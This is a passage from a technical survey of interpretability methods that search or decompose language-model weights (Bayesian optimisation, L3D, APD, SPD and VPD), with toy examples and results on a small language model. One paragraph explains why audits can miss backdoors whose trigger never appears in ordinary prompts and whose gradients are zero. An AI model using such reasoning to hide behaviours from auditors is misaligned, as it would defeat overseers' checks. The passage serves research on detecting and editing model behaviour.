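Scoring 5,000 models on 200 questions each requires a million generated answers. A more selective search can find a strong single model with fewer guesses. In *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?*, Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026) searched combinations of 64 random directions using Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each new guess by predicting its score from earlier results. With 200 guesses, they matched or beat the best of 1,000 random changes in most comparisons.

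But a better search can also be more likely to select models that score well by luck. On MATH-500, the models Cendra and colleagues selected scored highest on the selection questions but did worse than the unchanged model on new ones. In one search on Countdown, they found a model with 34 percent accuracy on new questions, while the average across ten searches was 20 percent. They did not find that model again in later searches, including some that used the same 64 directions.

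### Using gradients to find directions

All these methods learn what a change does only by trying it. A gradient shows at once how a score responds to a small change in each weight, which avoids most of the trial and error. However, the gradient for one input mixes everything the model does with that input. Chrisman and colleagues developed Local Loss Landscape Decomposition (L3D) to separate these gradients into directions that each matter for only a few inputs.

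It needs no score for a particular behaviour. For each input, L3D picks another input at random and measures the difference between the model's two outputs. It then calculates how changing the weights would move the first output towards or away from the second, which stays fixed. This gives a gradient

g = ∇D(f(x, W), y),

where D measures the difference, x is the first input and y is the model's output for the second. Chrisman and colleagues also considered comparing each output with an average output or a uniform one. They preferred real outputs because an average can lose the patterns that real outputs have, and a uniform output ignores them altogether.

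L3D then learns two matrices. The first, V_in, converts a gradient into one number for each direction. The method sets all but the largest of these numbers to zero, and the second matrix, V_out, uses the remaining ones to rebuild the gradient. Training adjusts both matrices to minimise the error

‖g − ĝ‖ / ‖g‖,

where ĝ is the rebuilt gradient. Each column of V_out is then a direction in weight space. To save memory, the method stores each direction in a compressed, low-rank form.

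For example, suppose a model with three weights has a gradient of (2, 0, 0) on some inputs and (0, 3, 3) on others. Each gradient is a multiple of one of two directions, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1)/√2. An input that uses both directions has a gradient of (2, 3, 3). If the method can use only one direction per input, its closest approximation is (0, 3, 3), and the error is 2/√22, or about 43 percent, of the gradient's length.

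### Tests with known answers

Chrisman and colleagues first tested L3D on toy networks where they knew which directions to expect. In the earlier network with five features and two hidden dimensions, L3D found the right direction for each feature despite a reconstruction error of 19 percent. They attribute the error to interference between features that are present together.

A harder test used a network that multiplies ten inputs by a matrix of random numbers. The network has only five hidden dimensions, so the calculations for different inputs must share weights. L3D found one direction for each input, with an error of 6.4 percent. The researchers could also estimate the original random numbers from these directions, up to a change of scale, with an R² of 0.92.

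In another network, the 30 inputs formed six groups of five, and the inputs in each group were always on or off together. Given eight directions, L3D used six, one for each group. Without the spare directions, training often got stuck.

The last toy network squares each of its five inputs, so its output is far from linear in the weights. L3D again found one direction per input, but the error rose to 32 percent, partly because the settings allowed an average of only half a direction per example. Moving the weights along one direction mainly changed the matching output. Larger steps also changed other outputs, though much less.

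### A small language model

Chrisman and colleagues then used L3D to find 100 directions in one attention layer of TinyStories-8M, a model with 8 million weights trained on simple children's stories. For each direction, they listed the texts it affected most and the next tokens whose scores it changed most. One direction affected texts ending in "Thank", where the most affected token was "you". Another affected phrases such as "shaking his" and "looked at each", where the top tokens were "head" and "other". A third affected texts ending in "Lily and", where the top tokens included other names.

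They highlight ten favourites but also publish the full list, and they judge most of the directions interpretable. This is promising for an attention layer, since activation-based methods have struggled with those. But the evidence is qualitative, and sensible groups of texts don't establish what the weights compute. The reconstruction error was also 40 percent, so the account leaves out a large part of the gradients.

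A lower error didn't make the directions easier to interpret. In a small image-recognition network, the error was only 23 percent, but many directions were harder to interpret than those in the language model, and 40 percent of them were unused.

*Gradient Atoms* (2026) applies a similar idea to the gradients of individual fine-tuning documents. It first rescales the gradients, because a few directions in which tiny changes strongly affect the loss would otherwise dominate the results.

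Both methods find directions without starting from a chosen behaviour, so a researcher has to inspect the directions to work out what they do. Chrisman and colleagues suggest a more targeted version of L3D, which would use pairs of outputs that differ in one behaviour, such as sycophancy or refusal.

### How far a gradient can be trusted

A gradient describes only what happens very close to the original weights. Suppose a neuron outputs ReLU(w − 1), and w is currently 0. Raising w to 2 makes the neuron output 1, but small changes to w don't change the output, so the gradient is zero and a gradient-based method wouldn't find the larger change.

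Dufour and colleagues measured how far a linear approximation holds in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. They made random changes to the weights and checked how often the approximation predicted the model's new top token at the positions in a text where the top token changed.

| Noise scale σ | Approximate length of step | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 42 | 94.7% |
| 0.001 | 84 | 89.7% |
| 0.002 | 167 | 75.9% |
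| 0.004 | 335 | 47.2% |
| 0.006 | 502 | 25.3% |

The approximation is good at the noise scale used in most of their experiments, but it soon gets worse as the scale increases. These figures are for random directions, most of which barely affect any given output. A step of the same length along a direction found with gradients would change the output much more, so the approximation would probably fail at a shorter step length.

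Chrisman and colleagues suspect that local methods work as well as they do because large models have more weights than they need. Different training methods might produce models that use their weights more efficiently, with more interference between computations. L3D also looks for computations that a model uses on only some inputs, so it could miss one used on every input.

### Many directions with the same effect

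When a model has more weights than it needs, many different settings of the weights can also work equally well, which researchers call degeneracy. For example, a model that computes w₁w₂x outputs 6x whether its weights are (2, 3) or (1, 6). Chrisman and colleagues cite singular learning theory, which studies how degeneracy affects learning, for the claim that large models are highly degenerate. They also hypothesise that a model's weights can change in even more ways when it only has to preserve its behaviour on part of the data.

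Degeneracy also means that different directions can produce the same new behaviour. To change the output from 6x to 9x, an engineer could move the weights by (1, 0), which gives (3, 3), or by (0, 1.5), which gives (2, 4.5). These directions are at right angles, but the resulting models give the same output for every input.

A real model with 7 billion weights has billions of independent directions perpendicular to the score's gradient, and a small enough step along any of them leaves the score almost unchanged. Adding such a step to a direction that works gives another that works about as well, so it is unsurprising that successful random directions look unrelated.

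Finding a direction that improves a task doesn't seem to identify the mechanism the model uses for it. This is an inference from the results, since none of these experiments tried to trace how a successful change worked. Dufour and colleagues got most of the same improvement by changing almost any component of the first layer, so a researcher who had tried only one component could easily have concluded that the ability was located in that component. They also got similar improvements without changing any weights.

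A search can also find directions that raise its score without producing the intended behaviour. For example, accuracy on a maths test can rise because the model formats its answers better or because it reasons better. L3D comes closer to identifying a mechanism than random search does, because it looks for directions that matter to few inputs, but degeneracy makes it doubtful that its directions are the only possible ones.

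A search for backdoors can fail for a different reason. If an auditor scores models by how often they misbehave on ordinary prompts, and none of those prompts contains the trigger, a backdoored model scores zero, and so does the same model with the backdoor removed. The score therefore can't distinguish them. Gradients may not help either. If the backdoor depends on a ReLU neuron that is active only when the trigger is present, the gradient for that neuron's weights is zero on every ordinary prompt. This is also an inference, and it assumes that the backdoor is perfectly hidden. Some real backdoors leave traces on ordinary prompts, such as the increased probability of "whale" that Petrowitsch and colleagues measured. But to use that trace as a score, an auditor would first have to suspect that the backdoor involved whales.

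## Splitting a model's weights into parts: the method

Parameter decomposition writes a model's weights as a sum of parts and trains the parts so that the model needs only a few of them on any one input. Like L3D, it starts without a chosen behaviour and looks for parts that each matter on few inputs, but it splits the weights instead of gradients. *Paper Summary*, a short guide from Goodfire, the company behind the latest version, also uses the example that an engineer should be able to delete the fact that the sky is blue from the weights without affecting prompts that don't need it.

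The pentagon network, which stores five features in two dimensions, shows what a good decomposition looks like. Its weight matrix W has two rows and five columns, one column per feature. The network computes ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where b is a list of constants. Braun and colleagues argue that the natural parts of W are five matrices, each with one column of W and zeros everywhere else. These matrices add up to W, and each has rank one. When an input contains a single feature, removing the other four features' matrices hardly changes the output. SVD would return at most two parts, because W has only two rows.

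### Four aims

Braun and colleagues started from the principle that the best description of something is the shortest one. Describing a network neuron by neuron is accurate, but the description is long, and many neurons do several unrelated things. The latest version of the method, by Bushnaq and colleagues, has four aims:

- Parameter faithfulness: the parts add up to the original weights.
- Minimality: the model needs as few parts as possible on any one input.
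- Mechanistic faithfulness: the parts needed on an input give the right output whichever of the other parts remain.
- Simplicity: each part contains as little computational machinery as possible.

Dropping any of these aims allows useless decompositions. In AXRP's *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (2025), a podcast interview, Sharkey points out that the whole network could count as a single part, which would satisfy every aim except simplicity. Treating each weight as a part would satisfy every aim except minimality.

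Mechanistic faithfulness rules out a less obvious failure, in which the parts form a lookup table of the data and reveal nothing about how the model works. Suppose a model has one weight, 2, which doubles its input, and the data contain only the inputs 1, 3 and 5. A decomposition could give each input its own part with a weight of 2, then add a leftover part of −4 so that the total is still 2. The parts are simple, they add up to the original weight, and the model needs only one at a time, because each input's part gives the right answer on its own. The decomposition fails only when someone leaves in a part that is supposed to be irrelevant. For example, if the part for the input 1 is left in alongside the part for the input 3, the input 3 gives 12 instead of 6.

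This aim also lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of parts explains the model's output on one text and a second set explains its output on another, the two sets together should still give the right output on both texts.

### Attribution-based decomposition

Braun and colleagues introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in January 2025. Each of its parts is a complete parameter vector, with as many numbers as the model has weights. A training step works as follows:

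1. Run the original model on a batch of inputs and use gradients to estimate how much each part contributes to each output. This estimate is the part's attribution.
2. Keep the parts with the largest attributions, up to a fixed number for the batch, and run the network with only those parts.
3. Adjust the parts so that the outputs move closer to the original ones, the sum of all the parts moves closer to the original weights, and the parts in use have lower rank.

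Braun and colleagues tested APD on toy networks for which they had worked out what the parts should be. On the pentagon network and a larger one with 40 features in ten dimensions, the parts pointed in nearly the right directions, with cosine similarities above 0.99. But they were too short, at 89 and 94 percent of the correct length, respectively. The researchers suspect that the penalty on rank, which also shrinks the parts, conflicted with reproducing the output.

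Another network had to compute x + ReLU(x) separately for each of 100 inputs, using only 50 neurons. It spread each calculation over several neurons, and each neuron took part in several calculations. APD still found a part for each input. When the researchers removed half of the parts at random, the error stayed small if they kept the parts for the inputs that were present, but rose sharply if they removed those parts. Some parts also contributed slightly to the calculation for a second input, more often when the 50 neurons were divided between two layers.

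APD needs too much memory for real models. Splitting a model with 67 million weights into 10,000 parts would mean storing 670 billion numbers. APD also gave the right answer only for a narrow range of settings. In particular, researchers have to decide how many parts to keep in each batch before they know what the parts are. Finally, APD relies on gradients, which describe the effect of small changes, even though removing a part can be a large change.

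### Stochastic decomposition

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) addressed all three problems. It replaced the full parameter vectors with subcomponents, rank-one matrices uvᵀ that each belong to a single weight matrix. For a 768 × 768 matrix, storing a subcomponent takes 1,536 numbers instead of 589,824.

They also replaced attributions with causal importance, a number g between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent on each input. If g is 0, removing all or part of the subcomponent should not affect the output. If g is 1, the subcomponent has to stay in full. If g is 0.95, shrinking the subcomponent by up to 5 percent should not affect the output.

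Measuring g directly would take far too many runs, so small neural networks learn to predict it. Training multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between its predicted g and 1, then compares the output with the original model's. If the prediction for a necessary subcomponent is too low, some of these random numbers will damage the output. A separate penalty keeps the predictions from all rising to 1.

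The table compares the two methods on the toy networks.

| Toy network | Attribution-based | Stochastic |
|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | Right directions, 11% too short | Right directions, length within 1% |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | Right directions, 6% too short | Right directions, length within about 1% |
| The same two networks with an identity matrix in the middle | Failed | Found the expected parts |
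| 100 functions, 50 neurons, one layer | One part per function in both matrices | One part per function in the input matrix only |
| 100 functions, 50 neurons, two layers | Mostly right, with more mixed parts | Found the expected parts |
| 102 functions, 51 neurons, three layers | Struggled | Found the expected parts |

The identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, tests for feature splitting, the tendency of sparse autoencoders and transcoders to divide features more finely as they get larger. The smaller network should yield five subcomponents for W and two for the identity matrix, which has rank two. The stochastic method had 20 subcomponents available for each matrix and used only the expected number. Splitting a subcomponent further would not have helped, since the pieces must still add up to the original weights and the network would need all of them at once.

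The two methods disagreed about the output matrix of the network with 100 functions. APD split it into roughly one part per function. The stochastic method found 50 subcomponents that the network used together on every input, which amounts to a single part of rank 50 that passes on the neurons' results. Bushnaq and colleagues think the stochastic answer is right and that APD kept the wrong number of parts. The stochastic method's parts matched the network's calculations more closely than APD's did. But they say they hadn't been sure which answer to expect, so this result is weaker evidence than a test whose answer was known in advance.

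The stochastic method is also sensitive to its settings. When the penalty on causal importance was too strong, it too split that output matrix into about 100 subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues later traced most of this splitting to training code that let the random multipliers fall slightly below zero. Results for the two- and three-layer networks also varied with the random seed.

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended the method to transformers, where a subcomponent's importance can depend on other tokens in the text. In a toy transformer, the extended method recovered induction heads. These attention heads find an earlier copy of the current token and help predict that the token after that copy will come next.

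### Subcomponents, importance and masks

The 2026 version is called adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD, and was the first to split up a whole language model. It writes each weight matrix as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ.

A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which leaves room for computations in superposition. For example, each attention value matrix in the small language model has 768 rows and 768 columns, and Bushnaq and colleagues gave it 1,024 subcomponents.

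Δ is whatever the subcomponents leave out, so the subcomponents and Δ always add up exactly to the original weights. Unlike a subcomponent, Δ can have high rank, so it could hide complicated computations. VPD discourages this by setting Δ's causal importance to zero on every input, so the model has to work without it.

A single transformer now predicts all the causal importances. At each token position, it takes the input activations of all 24 weight matrices and returns an importance for each of the model's 38,912 subcomponents. Judging by its dimensions, it has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model being explained.

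The masks limit how much such a large network can get away with. A mask m is the number that multiplies a subcomponent:

m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. If g is 1, the mask is always 1. If g is 0, the mask equals r, so it can be anything from 0 to 1. If g is 0.2 and r is 0.5, the mask is 0.6.

The masked matrix at that position is

W′ = m₁u₁v₁ᵀ + m₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + m_ΔΔ,

and the model's output with W′ in place of W should be almost the same for every choice of r.

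Using g itself as the mask would be simpler. Bushnaq and colleagues report that training this way easily gives almost perfect outputs, but that such outputs wouldn't show that the parts reflect the model's computation. The importance network could adjust every subcomponent by whatever amount gave the right answer. When the mask also depends on r, which the network doesn't control, the network can't rely on any particular setting of the subcomponents it has marked as unimportant.

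### Two parts that cancel

Testing whether a model still works after removing all the unimportant parts together isn't enough. Suppose that on a particular input, the rest of the model gives some token a score of 3, part A adds 2, and part B subtracts 2. Removing both parts leaves the score at 3, but removing only A lowers it to 1, and removing only B raises it to 5.

| Parts kept | Score |
|---|---|
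| A and B | 3 |
| Neither | 3 |
| Only A | 5 |
| Only B | 1 |

Removing either part alone changes the score by 2, so VPD has to count both as causally important. Removing both changes nothing because their effects cancel, so a test that removed them together would wrongly classify both as unnecessary. Real models contain cancellations like this; for example, other paths offset the large weight from "IN" to "utions".

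With masks, the score is 3 + 2m_A − 2m_B. If the importance network wrongly gives both parts an importance of 0, random masks produce a typical error of about 0.8, and the worst masks produce an error of 2. Training can reduce these errors by raising both importances to 1.

Random masks are much less effective when many small contributions cancel. Suppose there are 100 pairs of parts, and in each pair one part adds 0.1 and the other subtracts 0.1. Random masks typically change the total by only about 0.4, because most of the individual changes offset one another. Keeping every part that adds and removing every part that subtracts changes the total by 10.

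VPD therefore also uses adversarial masks. It adjusts r by gradient ascent to make the output as different as possible from the original, then trains the subcomponents and the importance network to keep the output close to the original under those masks. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained without adversarial masks for comparison, they could find masks that made the model's predictions worse than random guesses by reducing only supposedly unimportant subcomponents.

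But requiring complete protection against the worst masks would be too strict. In a model with superposition, inactive computations add small amounts of noise that mostly cancel out. Bushnaq and colleagues want to count these computations as unimportant, but a mask that kept only the positive noise could produce a large error, as in the example with 100 pairs.

Noise varies from one input to the next, whereas a real flaw in the decomposition affects many inputs in the same way. When evaluating a decomposition, VPD therefore uses the same values of r on every text in a batch. Sharing them across the whole dataset would be better but too slow. During training, each position in the batch has its own values of r, which carry over to the next batch and receive only three updates each time. This takes less compute and gives the values little chance to adapt to any one text.

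Bushnaq and colleagues aren't sure how robust a decomposition should be, but they suggest it only has to withstand the removals that someone studying or editing the model might realistically make.

### Redundant parts

Redundancy causes the opposite problem. In the earlier example, either of two activations made a model agree with the user. When two parts can replace each other like this, VPD's training loss is lowest if it marks one as important and the other as unimportant. The masks then never remove the part marked as important, so training never tests whether the other part could replace it. If an engineer deleted the "important" part to stop the behaviour, the model would still agree with the user.

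Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, warn that a decomposition can lose mechanisms in this way, and say that nobody has solved the problem for full decompositions either. The problem matters for safety because a list of the parts a model needs for a behaviour may leave out other parts that can produce it.

### The five loss terms

VPD trains the subcomponents and the importance network together by minimising a weighted sum of five losses. In the table, D is the KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The batch contains n tokens, and the matrices being decomposed have N weights. For each subcomponent, s is the sum of gᵖ over all tokens in the batch.

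| Loss | Formula | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | average of D(original output, output with adversarial masks) | 0.5 |
| Stochastic reconstruction | average of D(original output, output with random masks) | 0.5 |
| Importance minimality | (1/n) × sum of s over subcomponents | 0.0002 |
| Frequency minimality | (1/n) × sum of s log₂(1 + s) over subcomponents | 0.0001 |
| Size of the leftover | (1/N) × sum of the squared entries of every Δ | 10,000,000 |

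The two reconstruction losses enforce mechanistic faithfulness. Random masks keep training from stalling early and from concentrating on the worst cases while neglecting typical ones. In both losses, VPD masks a random subset of the weight matrices at each step, which tests more varied removals than masking all of them every time.

The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. An importance of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the penalty when p is 2 and about 0.76 when p is 0.4, so the penalty gradually approaches a count of the subcomponents with nonzero importance. Starting with the lower exponent would make training harder.

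The large coefficient for the leftover multiplies tiny squared entries, which averaged 0.0000024 at the end of training. Bushnaq and colleagues found that this coefficient needs little tuning, whereas the one for importance minimality is among the most sensitive settings. The decomposition reproduces the model badly if that coefficient is too high, and too many subcomponents are active at once if it is too low.

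### Why rank one isn't simple enough

A rank-one matrix can still combine unrelated mechanisms. Suppose one mechanism detects (1, 0), another detects (0, 1), and both write the same vector u. Their sum is

u(1, 0) + u(0, 1) = u(1, 1),

with the bracketed vectors written as rows. This is also a rank-one matrix, so the limit on rank allows a single subcomponent to do both jobs.

The importance penalty doesn't discourage merging either. If the model uses each mechanism on three tokens, and never both on the same token, the merged subcomponent is important on six tokens, the same total as for two separate subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a theoretical network with 64 computations in layers 21 neurons wide, where the same thing happens on a larger scale. Groups of eight computations share their input or output neurons, and each group adds up to a rank-one matrix.

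The frequency penalty breaks the tie in favor of splitting. It is 6 × log₂7, or about 16.8, for the merged subcomponent and 2 × 3 × log₂4, or 12, for the two separate ones. If the model used both mechanisms on the same six tokens, the merged subcomponent would have the lower penalty, because each separate one would then have a penalty of about 16.8.

On its own, this penalty would also favour the lookup table from the doubling example, since each of the table's parts works on only one input. VPD relies on the reconstruction losses to rule out the table.

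Bushnaq and colleagues justify the logarithm by considering how precisely someone would have to store each subcomponent. A rounding error does damage every time the model uses the subcomponent, so the subcomponents it uses more often need more precision. If the damage grows with the square of the error, a subcomponent that the model uses four times as often needs one more binary digit per number. But nobody has a general measure of how simple a computation is. Bushnaq and colleagues say they chose the formula mainly because it worked in experiments, and they aren't confident that it is the best one.

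### From subcomponents to whole mechanisms

A single mechanism may need several subcomponents, often from different matrices. The stochastic method's toy networks were simple enough that researchers could group subcomponents by eye. VPD adds a clustering step that merges groups of subcomponents when merging them shortens the description of which groups the model uses across the data. This step considers only subcomponents that are important at the same token position, so it can miss a mechanism that starts at one position and finishes at a later one.

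Clustering also complicates the example of A and B. If they were two halves of one mechanism, only the effect of removing both together would matter, and being unable to remove just one would be no reason to keep them. But VPD clusters subcomponents only after training, so its masks treat each one as separate. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the test somewhat stricter than necessary, and don't know whether it causes problems in practice.

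### Decomposing only part of what a model does

VPD takes a lot of compute because it has to account for everything the model does. Vigouroux and Sharkey's targeted version looks for the subcomponents that matter on a chosen set of texts and leaves everything else in Δ.

It trains on two streams of data. On the chosen texts, adversarial masks can remove Δ, so the subcomponents have to reproduce the output without it. On ordinary texts, Δ always stays in place. The ordinary texts are necessary because a narrow set of inputs covers only some directions in activation space. Without the ordinary texts, the subcomponents could do anything in the other directions, and removing one might damage unrelated behaviour.

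On the toy network with 100 functions, Vigouroux and Sharkey targeted three inputs and recovered three mechanisms in the input matrix. The targeted decomposition worked with as few as five subcomponents per matrix, compared with at least 100 for the full decomposition, and took about 500 training steps instead of 2,500.

### What the method assumes

All these versions assume that networks have separable mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues assume that each input uses only some of a network's mechanisms, and say that otherwise nobody could divide the network into functional units. They also note that applying the idea of "ground truth" mechanisms to networks larger than toy models requires a philosophical commitment. Training will return a set of parts for any network, so getting one is not evidence that the assumption is true. Better evidence would be that a few parts reproduce the model's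 output on each input and that the reconstruction stays accurate under masks it wasn't trained on.

The method tells mechanisms apart by when the model needs them, so it has little basis for separating mechanisms that the model always needs. A network may have several of these, even if its mechanisms are separable. In an online discussion of Bushnaq and colleagues' work, one comment accepts that VPD would have trouble separating many circuits in the same layer if the model used them on every token.

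The mechanisms also have to add together in the weights. They don't in Olah and colleagues' example, where one weight doubles two opposite features. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that this objection applies to APD. VPD could keep the shared weight as a single subcomponent, but that subcomponent would serve both features. The frequency penalty couldn't separate the two uses, because the model would need both halves of the weight for either feature.

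There may not be a single correct decomposition. The rank-50 part in the toy network, for example, can be split into 50 rank-one matrices in infinitely many ways. Bushnaq and colleagues think a real network may have a range of equally good decompositions.

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, try to narrow the choice by tying each subcomponent to a feature in the model's activations and switching it on only when that feature is present. The active subcomponents must reproduce the output of the weight matrix itself, which gives a more direct training signal than the model's final output. Cao and colleagues also tried VPD's requirements that the subcomponents add up to the original weights and withstand removal in any combination, but left both out because they had mixed or negative effects.

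This makes the method easier to apply to large models, but it removes the main protection against parts that reproduce the right outputs without reflecting how the model computes them. Matching each matrix's output reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. The lookup table for the doubling model would also pass that test, because each of its parts gives the right output on its own input.

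## Splitting a model's weights into parts: what it found in a language model

Bushnaq and colleagues tried VPD on a small language model they had trained on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text and code. In the finished decomposition, only 9,972 of the 38,912 available subcomponents were in use, meaning that their average causal importance was above one in a million. At a typical token position, the model needed about 205 subcomponents, or 2.1 percent of those in use.

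That is eight or nine per matrix, whereas an SVD of one of these matrices can have up to 768 terms. The second layer uses only 848 subcomponents and needs about 19 at each position, while the last layer uses 3,472 and needs 92.

### How well the parts reproduce the model

A short list of parts is useful only if the model still performs well using just those parts. The table gives the loss on new text when the model runs on different selections of subcomponents, always without the leftover matrices Δ. For the last column, Bushnaq and colleagues found the point in the original training run where the model had the same loss, and calculated the share of total pretraining compute it had used by then.

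| Weights used | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks on the unimportant subcomponents | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The two measures give very different impressions because loss falls slowly late in training, when a difference of 0.01 corresponds to 18 percent of the compute. With a loss of 3.02 instead of 2.71, the probability of the correct next token is typically about a quarter lower. The important parts therefore reproduce most of the model's ordinary predictions, but they predict no better than the model did after 8 percent of its training.

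Few papers on other methods report this measure. Bushnaq and colleagues could find only one comparison, a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features that recovered 10 percent when it replaced a single layer of GPT-4. VPD recovered a similar share while replacing every layer, though of a far smaller model. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that the comparison assumes both models used their training compute about equally well.

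The results are much worse when the masks are chosen to do damage. The next table shows how far the output moved from the original, measured by KL divergence, after different numbers of gradient ascent steps on the masks.

| Adversarial steps | Divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. So by 160 steps, the masked model assigns high probability to wrong tokens, even though the masks can fully remove only subcomponents with an importance of zero. The search used the same values of r for all 128 texts in a batch, but it could adjust tens of thousands of these values, so it may still have exploited quirks of that batch.

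For now, calling a part "unimportant" means roughly that it is safe to remove unless someone searches hard for a bad combination of parts to remove. Bushnaq and colleagues don't aim for complete robustness, since a strong search can exploit harmless noise. If an engineer removed the parts a model uses on biology texts, they would be very unlikely to pick the worst possible combination for some unrelated text. But Bushnaq and colleagues think a much more robust decomposition is achievable, and they don't know whether this one is robust enough for explanations of single texts to be combined into an account of the whole model.

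### Comparison with transcoders

The main alternative to VPD is transcoders, which are wide replacements for MLP layers. Bushnaq and colleagues trained two kinds on the same model, one that writes only to its own layer's output and one that also writes to later layers. When they replaced all four MLP layers at once, VPD gave a lower loss than the transcoders for the same number of active parts, under all three ways they tried of counting parts.

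This test wasn't quite fair, because VPD learns to match the model's final output, whereas transcoders normally learn to match the activations at each layer. When the researchers retrained the transcoders on the final output, VPD no longer had a clear advantage. The best transcoders raised the loss by 0.18 when every layer received its original input, compared with about 0.42 for VPD.

However, those transcoders did badly under conditions they weren't trained for. They raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5 when each layer instead received the output of the replaced layers before it, including their errors. Transcoders trained on inputs with these errors raised the loss by as little as 0.32 on such inputs, but by 1.6 to 2.2 on clean ones. They had apparently learned to correct one another's errors, which the original layers never had to do. VPD raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 in every test.

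Bushnaq and colleagues call the higher loss "the expected cost of faithfulness". This explanation has some merit, because VPD runs pieces of the original weights through the original architecture. But VPD also trains with random subsets of the matrices masked, under conditions much like those in the tests. Its stability is therefore weaker evidence of faithfulness than it would be if the test conditions were new.

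### Whether the parts are meaningful and stable

The researchers measured how coherent each subcomponent was by giving a language model judge several texts on which the subcomponent was important and one on which it wasn't, then asking the judge to find the odd one out. When they ignored importances below 0.1, VPD scored about as well as ordinary transcoders and better than transcoders trained on the final output.

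They also checked for feature splitting by giving VPD between half and four times as many subcomponents. The number that VPD used stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (on a stricter count than the one above), while the number of transcoder features in use grew almost in proportion to the number available. This is good evidence that VPD doesn't use more subcomponents just because more are available.

Different runs don't find the same parts. Bushnaq and colleagues reran VPD with new random seeds and matched each vector to the most similar one in another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.48 for the u vectors and 0.52 for the v vectors. It was 0.13 for untrained subcomponents, 0.81 for ordinary single-layer transcoders, and 0.44 or less for transcoders trained on the final output. For VPD's whole rank-one matrices, where u and v both have to match, the similarity was 0.28.

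If a network has many equally good decompositions, as they suspect, finding a particular subcomponent in one run is not enough reason to treat it as *the* mechanism for something. The instability also undermines another of their tests for splitting. Only 2.7 percent of the subcomponents in the smallest VPD run had more than one match in the largest, compared with 57 percent of features for single-layer transcoders. But if VPD's subcomponents seldom match across runs at all, few will have more than one match, whether or not they split.

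### Attention to recent tokens

Attention layers have been hard to take apart because several heads can share one job. VPD offers a way around this, since a subcomponent of a query or key matrix can extend over all the heads in a layer. Suppose x is the activation at the current token and x′ the activation at an earlier one. A head's attention score between them is then a sum over pairs of subcomponents, one from the query matrix and one from the key matrix:

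score = sum of (v_q·x) × (u_q·Ru_k) × (v_k·x′).

R is a rotation that depends on the distance between the two tokens, which is how this model encodes position. Only the outer factors depend on the text, so researchers can calculate the middle one in advance from the weights and the distance for each pair of query and key subcomponents. The model's second layer uses 15 query subcomponents and 48 key subcomponents, which makes 720 pairs.

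One of these pairs seems to produce most of the layer's attention to recent tokens. Both of its subcomponents are important on more than 96 percent of tokens. Their middle factor is large for tokens just before the current one and weak or negative for tokens further back, and this pattern appears in several of the layer's six heads. One head puts about 60 percent of its attention on the previous token, so a researcher studying heads would probably label it the "previous token head" and not look further. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens dropped sharply in every head that had shown it. Removing any other query subcomponent made no visible difference.

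The same query subcomponent also pairs with a key subcomponent for punctuation, brackets and line breaks. Together they direct attention to boundaries further back in the text. In a more specialised pair, the query subcomponent responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems" and the key subcomponent responds to the word "it", so the pair picks out phrases like "it is". But it sometimes links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

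The evidence for these other pairs comes mostly from which tokens they connect in sample texts. The removal test strengthens the case for the previous-token pair, because a large middle factor alone could be misleading. The Transformer Circuits Thread study of interference found both helpful and harmful connections at every size.

### How the model predicts "her"

Bushnaq and colleagues followed a computation through the whole model using the sentence "The princess lost her crown." After "lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Hundreds of subcomponents are active on even a short prompt, so the researchers searched for a smaller set that would preserve this prediction under random and adversarial masks, and found one with 150 subcomponents. They then used gradients to estimate how strongly each subcomponent directly affected the later ones.

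The two strongest paths to "her" are easy to follow:

- The first layer's MLP picks up from "princess" that the word is female. Attention in the last layer copies this to the position of "lost", where it raises the score for "her". The query and key subcomponents involved are active on almost every token, so the information travels as part of general attention to the previous token. Removing the subcomponent that writes it to the stream changes the full model's top prediction to "his".
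- The MLPs in the first and third layers respond to "lost" as a verb and raise the scores of pronouns that could follow it.

When the researchers dropped the random and adversarial masks from the search, only six subcomponents remained, nearly all on these two paths. The table shows the probability of "her" for the two circuits under different masks.

| Circuit | Importances used as masks | Random masks | Adversarial masks |
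|---|---|---|---|
| 150 subcomponents | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| 6 subcomponents | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |

The six-part circuit leaves out the parts that suppress competing predictions, as tests with adversarial masks show. Drori's small circuits in weight-sparse models had a similar problem. The six-part circuit still looks like an excellent explanation because it is short, makes sense, and predicts "her" more confidently than the full model. It also works when "lady" replaces "princess". Researchers should probably be suspicious when a circuit outperforms the model it came from.

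Another example shows that the easier test can be misleading. On the text "< u , v >", the model gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. Removing the second layer's attention output subcomponents at that position reduces this to 0.015, so they matter. Yet when the researchers removed them from the circuit for this prediction and used the importances as masks, the probability stayed at almost exactly 1. With adversarial masks, it fell to 0.021.

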